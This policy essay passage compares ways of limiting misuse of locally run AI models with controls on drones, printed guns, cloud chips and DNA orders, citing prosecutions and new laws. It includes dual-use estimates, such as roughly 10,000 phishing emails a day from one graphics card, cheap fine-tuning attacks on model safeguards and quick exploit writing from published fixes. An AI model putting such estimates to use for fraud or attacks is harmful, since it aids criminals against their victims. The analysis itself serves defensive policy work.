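In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training powerful models. No final rule appears to have followed. The November 2026 rule is narrower. It mainly gives data centres a reason to find out where their corporate customers and those customers' parent companies are based, though V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers* describes it as an identity rule. The rule doesn't require a check on every individual who rents a few chips, and a company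 could stay below its threshold by using several unconnected data centres.

A general identity check on cloud customers would be cheap, because cloud companies already bill them. But it would prevent less than a background check on gun buyers does, because the law bars felons from buying guns but not from renting computers. Apart from people under sanctions, cloud companies would have few customers to refuse. The main benefit would be helping investigators connect a rented machine to a customer after a crime. Criminals would respond by using stolen identities or foreign companies that don't ask for identification. Still, this is probably the hardware control most likely to affect them.

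The controls differ greatly in whom they affect:

| | State programme | Company | Criminal group | Person at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Delay large purchases and raise their cost | Bind exporters and foreign buyers | Little effect | Little or none |
| Location checks | Expose some smuggled chips | Bind foreign data centres | Matter only if it buys smuggled chips | Little or none |
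| Cloud identity checks | Front companies can evade them | Easy to apply | Leave a trail if it rents | None if the person owns a card |

The last column is the most important one for locally run models, and it is nearly empty.

### Consumer cards and visible purchases

A government could control sales of consumer graphics cards, but too many people already own them. Manufacturers ship tens of millions a year, and although only some have enough memory to run a 30-billion-parameter model, nearly all their buyers want them for ordinary purposes. A law restricting these cards would mostly affect gamers, whereas a law on gun barrels mostly affects people who make or repair guns.

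Old graphics cards also become more useful as models improve. A gun kit bought in 2021 still makes the same pistol, but an RTX 4090 bought in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, can now run models far better than anything the public could use then. Even if governments stopped every new sale, people could do more each year with the cards they already had.

Supporters of hardware controls can reply that serious misuse requires more than one graphics card. Someone who wants to run many copies of a model, or retrain a large one, has to buy or rent equipment, and sellers can see those transactions. Whether serious misuse requires this much hardware depends on the kind of misuse.

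It isn't true of mass fraud. At 35 tokens per second, one card running the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model produces about three million tokens a day. If a phishing email takes 300 tokens, that is

35 × 86,400 ÷ 300 ≈ 10,000 emails a day

which is more than most fraudsters could follow up. (Programs that write several emails at once would produce many more.)

Retraining can be inexpensive too. Training all of a model's weights typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the program has to store corrections and running averages as well as the weights. A model with 30 billion parameters therefore needs 480 GB, and one with a trillion needs 16 TB, or 200 H100s. Training only an adapter can avoid most of this memory use. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB card. Each fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*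 would cost about $100 at the same rental price, which is too small a purchase for a seller to notice.

The reply is much stronger for the largest models. AI chips for data centres cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Running 24 H100s takes about 17 kilowatts before cooling, which is more than many homes can supply. If models had to be that large to give real help with a biological weapon or a difficult computer intrusion, a would-be attacker would have to deal with a chip seller, a cloud company or someone who already owned a server. Training a new model near the frontier takes thousands of chips and is even harder to hide.

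A sensible rule would leave consumer cards alone and require sellers and cloud companies to record who gets data-centre hardware. American gun dealers already have to report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five business days. A similar report for large chip orders would burden few people, though it would miss a group that bought its servers second-hand. Regulators would have to lower the threshold as smaller machines became more capable. Within a year or two of a new AI ability appearing, they might have to lower it so far that it covered gaming computers, and the records would then no longer be worth the burden of keeping them.

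## Punishing misuse and protecting targets

Once someone owns a drone, a printer or a graphics card, a government can still punish misuse or make likely targets harder to attack. Neither approach needs the manufacturer's help, so both should carry over to locally run models more easily than controls on design or sale.

### Prosecutions for dangerous flights

Illegal drone flights at the 2026 football World Cup carried severe maximum penalties, but few pilots seem to have faced them. The FAA created nearly 250 temporary no-drone zones around stadiums, fan festivals, team hotels and training sites, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). Anyone who flew in one risked a year in prison, a $100,000 fine, civil penalties of up to $75,000 per violation and permanent loss of the drone,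 according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The FBI still detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the zones, according to Putman's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026).

Reuters' *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites* (2026) mentions only "several arrests" by mid-July. Early in the tournament, federal prosecutors in Houston filed criminal complaints against four residents, according to DroneDJ (2026). Kansas City may have been stricter. About a week into the tournament, authorities there had detected 22 drones, seized 16 and issued at least five federal criminal citations, according to Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026).

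A penalty's deterrent effect depends on how likely it is as well as how large:

*expected penalty = chance of punishment × penalty*

If courts fined 20 of the 1,600 pilots $5,000 each, the expected fine would be about $63 per pilot. If the 700 seized drones were worth $800 each, the expected loss from seizure would be $350 per pilot. Only the drone counts are real and the other figures are hypothetical, but on almost any plausible figures a pilot could expect to lose more from seizure than from going to court. Seizure is also immediate and doesn't require a trial.

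Neither penalty deters people who don't realise they are breaking the law or who underestimate the danger. The man whose drone hit the firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles in January 2025 had launched it to look at the fire and then lost sight of the drone. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison and ordered him to pay for the damage.

### Gangs that fly drugs into prisons

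Prison smugglers know they are breaking the law, so long sentences ought to have more effect on them. British courts have imposed such sentences for years. *Drugs into prison drone gang sentenced to 40 years* (Root, 2018) describes seven gang members who made 55 deliveries in 14 months. Recorded drone incidents at prisons in England and Wales then rose from 122 in 2019 to more than 1,050 in 2023 and 1,712 in the year to March 2025, according to the engineering institution IET. Staff may have become better at reporting drones, but any deterrent effect of the sentences was too small to stop the growth.

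Police have continued to catch smugglers. NWROCU's *Two men jailed for drone smuggling into prisons* (2025) reports a combined sentence of nine years and ten months after a ten-month investigation in north-west England. In March 2026 a London court sentenced seven men to terms ranging from two years and three months to five years and three months. The Metropolitan Police's *Drone gang behind majority of London prison drops jailed* reports that they made more than 50 deliveries in three months, about four times the monthly rate of the gang in Root's article.

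The London investigation began with a tip. Officers watched the prisons, used phone records to show that the suspects had been nearby, and downloaded flight data from drones found in or around the prisons. The flight data was the only evidence specific to drones. The police do not mention registration or Remote ID in their account, and Remote ID helps only if the drone is broadcasting.

### How police find people who print guns

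In October 2014 a Japanese court sentenced Yoshitomo Imura, a college employee, to two years in prison for making guns with a 3D printer. Police had found five guns at his home and concluded that two could fire lethal rounds, though he had no ammunition. He had drawn attention by posting videos of his work online.

Police found other offenders by equally ordinary means:

| Case | What led police to the gun | Sentence |
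|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2014 | The maker's own videos | 2 years |
| London, 2019 | A search for cannabis | 3 years |
| Texas, 2019 | Gunshots that officers heard in a wood | 8 years |

The man in Texas was under a court order not to possess guns, and a background check had stopped him from buying one. He then built a rifle from a printed part and others he had bought. He was carrying a list of politicians' names and addresses, so the officers who heard him may have prevented a much worse crime.

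No rule about printers or files led police to the weapon in any of these cases, but the law determined what they could do once they found it. Japan could imprison a man who had hurt nobody and had no bullets, because making the gun was itself a crime. In much of the United States, someone with a clean record could have made the same gun legally, and police would have had to wait until he broke a law.

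These cases probably make policing look more effective than it is, because they include only people who got caught. Someone who prints a gun, keeps quiet about it and avoids other crimes is unlikely to appear in any record.

### Offences of possessing gun files

New South Wales allows police to intervene even earlier. Since 2015 it has been a crime there to possess a digital blueprint for making a gun on a 3D printer or computer-controlled milling machine, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Tasmania later created a similar offence. New Jersey's law, by contrast, does not punish residents for merely having a gun file.

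A possession offence is useful when police find the file before its owner has made a gun. It doesn't help them find the file, because they have to search the computer to tell it from other data. In 2017 police in Sydney charged a man with having blueprints after he reportedly advertised a replica pistol on Facebook as a joke. The offence is therefore most likely to be an extra charge against someone police already suspect.

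In *(Un)lock and (Un)loaded*, Tan, Situmeang and Disemadi (2023) argue that rules on printed guns should interfere as little as possible with 3D printing in general. Making it an offence to possess gun files interferes little, because people who print toys and spare parts have no reason to own one. But a teenager who downloads a famous design out of curiosity and never prints it commits the same offence as someone preparing an attack, so a fair result depends on the good sense of prosecutors and judges.

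### Models made to produce abuse images

Britain has now applied the same idea to AI. Making, possessing or sharing sexual images of children was already illegal, including AI-generated ones, but possessing a model adapted to produce them was not. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply anything "made or adapted" for that purpose. The definition includes programs and electronic information, so it should cover the small adapter files that people share for image models.

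The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet says that offenders fine-tune ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The government puts the increase at 26,385%, which implies 13 videos the year before. The charity also found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

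According to the factsheet, the law is not meant to punish developers whose general-purpose models other people misuse. The law also protects a host that unknowingly stores a model the law covers, if the host removes the file promptly after learning what it is. Someone who receives such a model without asking for it has a defence if they do not keep it for an unreasonable time.

The offence had not come into force by late August 2026, so its effect is unknown. Detection will probably work as it does for gun files. In 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced a man to 18 years for making abuse images from photographs of real children, and for related crimes. An undercover officer had found him in an online chatroom. The Act also lets border officers make a suspected traveller unlock his phone for a scan. But the scan recognises only images already in a police database, so it would miss a model.

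Parliament could extend this approach to a few other kinds of model. A model fine-tuned to help people build biological weapons has almost no innocent use except in safety tests, such as OpenAI's on gpt-oss, which the law would need to exempt. The approach is much less suitable for models fine-tuned for hacking, because people who defend networks want them too.

### Crimes that victims can see

The American Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including realistic AI fakes. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, websites have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain's new Act sets the same time limit and bans "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, according to UKTN (2026).

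These rules avoid the main difficulty with locally run models, which is that nobody can see a person generating a fake image at home. The victim may well see the image once it is published, and does not need to know which model made it. The 48-hour rule can help even if police never identify the publisher. But it comes too late for someone whose classmates have already saved the picture, and it does little about private groups where the victim never sees the image. Websites can also take down models made to imitate real people, but by then users may have their own copies.

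### When punishment is not enough

De Gregorio notes that investigators will struggle to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model, because the user can turn off any watermark and nobody else keeps a record. This may not prevent a prosecution, since a fraudster still has to receive the money and a court can convict him without knowing what wrote his emails. In 2024 a Tokyo court gave a man a suspended three-year sentence for using AI to write malicious software. Police had first arrested him over a different offence.

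Finding the person responsible is the harder problem. In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed Gatwick Airport, near London, for more than a day and disrupted about 1,000 flights. Police arrested a local couple who had nothing to do with it and later paid them £200,000 in compensation. They never found a culprit, and the sightings were doubtful enough that some people wonder whether there was a drone. Investigators of AI-assisted cyberattacks often face another obstacle, because the suspect may live in a country that won't extradite him.

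Some offenders also don't expect to live until trial or don't care about prison, and others cause more harm than any sentence could match. A court can order a man who defrauded ten people to repay them, and imprisoning him may deter other fraudsters. No sentence would undo an engineered pandemic, and the threat of prison is unlikely to deter someone willing to start one. Criminal law can still help prevent an attack if it makes preparation illegal and police learn of the plan, but relying on that alone would be reckless.

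### New powers to bring down drones

Police can stop a drone by jamming its radio link, feeding it false signals, taking over its controls or physically damaging it. American law long made all of these methods risky for local police. Taking control of a drone could count as computer hacking, and shooting one down could count as destroying an aircraft. Even detecting a drone could violate wiretapping law if it involved intercepting the drone's signals. In 2018 Congress exempted the Justice Department and Homeland Security from these laws when they protected certain sites, but it did not exempt state or local police.

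The SAFER SKIES Act, signed on 18 December 2025, extended similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. A federal rule published in July 2026 created two certificates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). One covers detecting drones and warning their operators, and officers can earn it through a free online course. The other covers disabling or seizing control of drones and normally requires two weeks of residential training with the FBI.

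Certified officers can use only approved equipment. Before they act against a drone, they must decide that it poses a credible threat, and their response must be proportionate. Their agency must notify the FAA within five minutes of switching on equipment that can disable drones, and report any action to the FBI's training centre within 48 hours. By 1 July 2026 the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies, so most places cannot yet use the new powers.

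Jamming is also legally complicated because federal law forbids deliberate interference with licensed radio signals. In July 2026 the FCC permitted qualifying agencies to operate approved systems for 180 days, until the end of December unless it grants an extension. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes the objections of CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. CTIA wants explicit protection for lawful communications and a closely monitored trial before local police start jamming. It also argues that the FCC can't exempt local police from a ban that Congress left in place.

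The request for a trial seems reasonable. Jamming could disrupt phones that people in a stadium may need in an emergency, and police have little experience of using it there. Delay also carries risks, but federal teams can cover the largest events in the meantime.

### The civil-liberties objection

In *Drones For Them But Not For Us?*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) accepts that some drones are dangerous but argues that Congress gave police these powers without adequate checks or protection for journalism. Drones have recorded protests, and an amateur photographer in Texas used one to discover a river of pig's blood flowing from a slaughterhouse, which led to criminal charges. Stanley also mentions cases in which police falsely accused drone pilots of endangering others because officers objected to the flights.

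The July rule, which came out after his paper, addresses part of this objection. It bars agencies from using the powers "solely" to interfere with people exercising First Amendment rights. The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because an officer who wants to stop someone filming can usually cite safety too. A court might reject that explanation months later, but by then the chance to film the event would be gone.

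According to Stanley, security officials say they can resolve virtually all illegal flights by finding the pilot and talking to him. If so, the less intrusive certificate is more useful. Governments could expand detection quickly and reserve jammers for the rare cases when the pilot cannot be found or will not land. They could also require agencies to publish each decision to bring down a drone, with the reason, so that reporters and courts can spot abuse.

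### What drone defences have achieved

The World Cup operation seized about 44 drones for every 100 it detected, and there were no reported drone attacks on matches. These facts don't show how much harm the operation prevented, because most of the pilots were probably just careless, and nobody knows whether anyone had planned an attack and given up.

Host cities and states received $250 million in federal grants for drone defence before the tournament, or roughly $360,000 for each drone seized. The per-drone figure overstates the cost, because cities can use the equipment again, including at the 2028 Olympics. Even so, few ordinary sports grounds could afford a similar operation.

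Interception is riskier at airports, where jamming or a falling drone could endanger aircraft. With detection equipment, controllers can at least check whether a reported drone is real. Better detection might have allowed Gatwick to reopen its runway sooner, even if police had still failed to find anyone responsible.

British prisons have the clearest before-and-after figures. The prison and probation service for England and Wales recorded 1,497 drone incidents in the year to March 2026, 13% fewer than the year before (HMPPS, 2026). It counts only drones that staff have seen, and it warns against attributing changes to any one security measure.

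Ordinary policing could explain much of the fall of 215 incidents. The London gang made more than 50 deliveries in three months, a rate of about 200 a year, and police arrested four of its members just before the latest reporting year began. The gang's removal would account for nearly the whole decline if it had worked at that pace all year, staff had seen every delivery and nobody had replaced it. None of these assumptions is safe (staff surely miss some deliveries at night), but the comparison shows that one successful investigation can lower the national total enough to look like a wider trend.

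Drug finds rose by 1% over the same period, to 26,630. Smugglers may have switched to other routes or carried more on each flight, or staff may have searched better. Fewer drone sightings therefore don't mean that fewer drugs reached prisoners.

Steel window grilles are the simplest of the prisons' defences and perhaps the most instructive. IET reports a plan to fit 13,000 of them. A grille makes it harder to pass a package through a window, regardless of who built the drone or whether its owner registered it. It can't be jammed or reprogrammed, but it doesn't stop packages dropped in a yard, and each window needs its own.

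The main difficulty has been getting the protection installed. The prison service spent only 75% of a £100 million security budget in 2019–2022 and £67 million of the next £97 million, according to a National Audit Office report summarised in The Independent's *New report says prisons are too slow to respond to drone smuggling*. Drone incidents rose steeply in the same years. In June 2026, the government announced another £35 million for the most vulnerable prisons, according to the Ministry of Justice's *New measures to tackle prison drones, drugs and boost employment*.

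### The PHP emergency and the race to repair software

For a cyberattack, the closest equivalent to a window grille is a repaired program, because removing a flaw stops every attack that depends on it. But the repair has to reach people before the attackers do, and there was very little time for that in June 2024. On 6 June, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, fixed a critical flaw that let attackers run their own commands on some Windows servers.

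Working attack code was public by the next day, and criminals began using the flaw to install ransomware within days, so an administrator who waited for a weekly maintenance day could be too late.

The flaw affected PHP only on Windows, and most websites run on other systems. A flaw that affected every PHP site would have been far more dangerous.

A fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so publishing it starts a race. If half of the remaining vulnerable sites install the fix every *h* days, and attackers need *t* days to produce a working attack, the share still exposed when they are ready is

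2^(−t/h)

| Half of remaining sites repaired every | Attack ready after 14 days | Attack ready after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 25% | 91% |
| 1 day | Under 0.01% | 50% |

If attackers need two weeks to exploit a published fix, halving the number of unpatched sites every week leaves a tolerable quarter of them exposed, and halving it every day leaves almost none. If a model can produce an attack within a day, even daily halving leaves half the sites exposed. Open-weight models can already turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks cheaply, so defenders should expect more attacks to arrive as quickly as the one on PHP did.

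Automatic updates are the obvious response, because they don't depend on a busy administrator reading the news. Large hosting companies can also install a fix privately before its maintainers announce it, if everyone involved can keep the secret. Software that watches a network for unusual behaviour may catch some intruders in the meantime, but De Gregorio warns that it can produce more false alarms than a security team can handle.

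The organisations with the least money will be the slowest to fix security flaws. A hospital may be unable to restart an old machine on short notice, and some devices have no maker left to repair them. If governments expect downloadable models to keep improving at hacking, paying for these repairs is probably a better use of money than trying to find out who is running a model at home.

### Screening orders for DNA

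Someone trying to build a biological weapon may need synthetic DNA, and most laboratories buy it from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. This screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a closed model, an open model or a book.

Like print-blocking software, screening compares a design with a list of dangerous ones, but it has several advantages. The check runs on the supplier's computers, where the customer can't switch it off. The supplier knows who is ordering and can ask a biologist to review a doubtful case. A false alarm delays one order by a few days, and the customers are mostly universities and companies that can explain what they are doing.

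The supplier can also update the check at any time. In October 2025 researchers at Microsoft and several DNA companies reported in *Science* that some screening tools missed AI-designed variants of known toxins. After the companies improved their software, it caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

Suppliers screen orders unevenly. In a test that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Companies that screen carefully bear the cost and may lose customers to those that don't. The United States made screening a condition of some federal research funding in 2024, and the president ordered officials to revise that policy in May 2025. But that condition doesn't bind private buyers who receive no federal money. Legally requiring every supplier to screen orders would close that gap and stop careless companies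 from undercutting careful ones.

Machines that make short pieces of DNA in the user's own laboratory could weaken this control, much as 3D printers weakened controls on gun kits. For now, only a few manufacturers make this specialised equipment, so governments can require built-in screening and customer checks before the machines become common. Screening can't stop an attacker who steals a pathogen or gets it from nature, so defences such as disease surveillance and vaccines would still be necessary.

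### Whom protection leaves out

Every target an attacker might choose needs its own protection. If a prison puts grilles on one wing, smugglers can fly drones to another, and if one company's software is up to date, a criminal can try the next company. DNA screening is unusually efficient because a few hundred suppliers stand between a very large number of possible attackers and victims. Repairing websites is less efficient because millions of owners have to do it.

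Some victims can't protect themselves at all. No repair stops a model from imitating a person's face, and few people would want to remove every photograph of themselves from the internet. For these victims, fast removal of the fakes and a real chance of prosecution matter far more than they would in a pandemic. Most of the offenders in these cases are also easier to find than an anonymous hacker abroad, because many know the victim.
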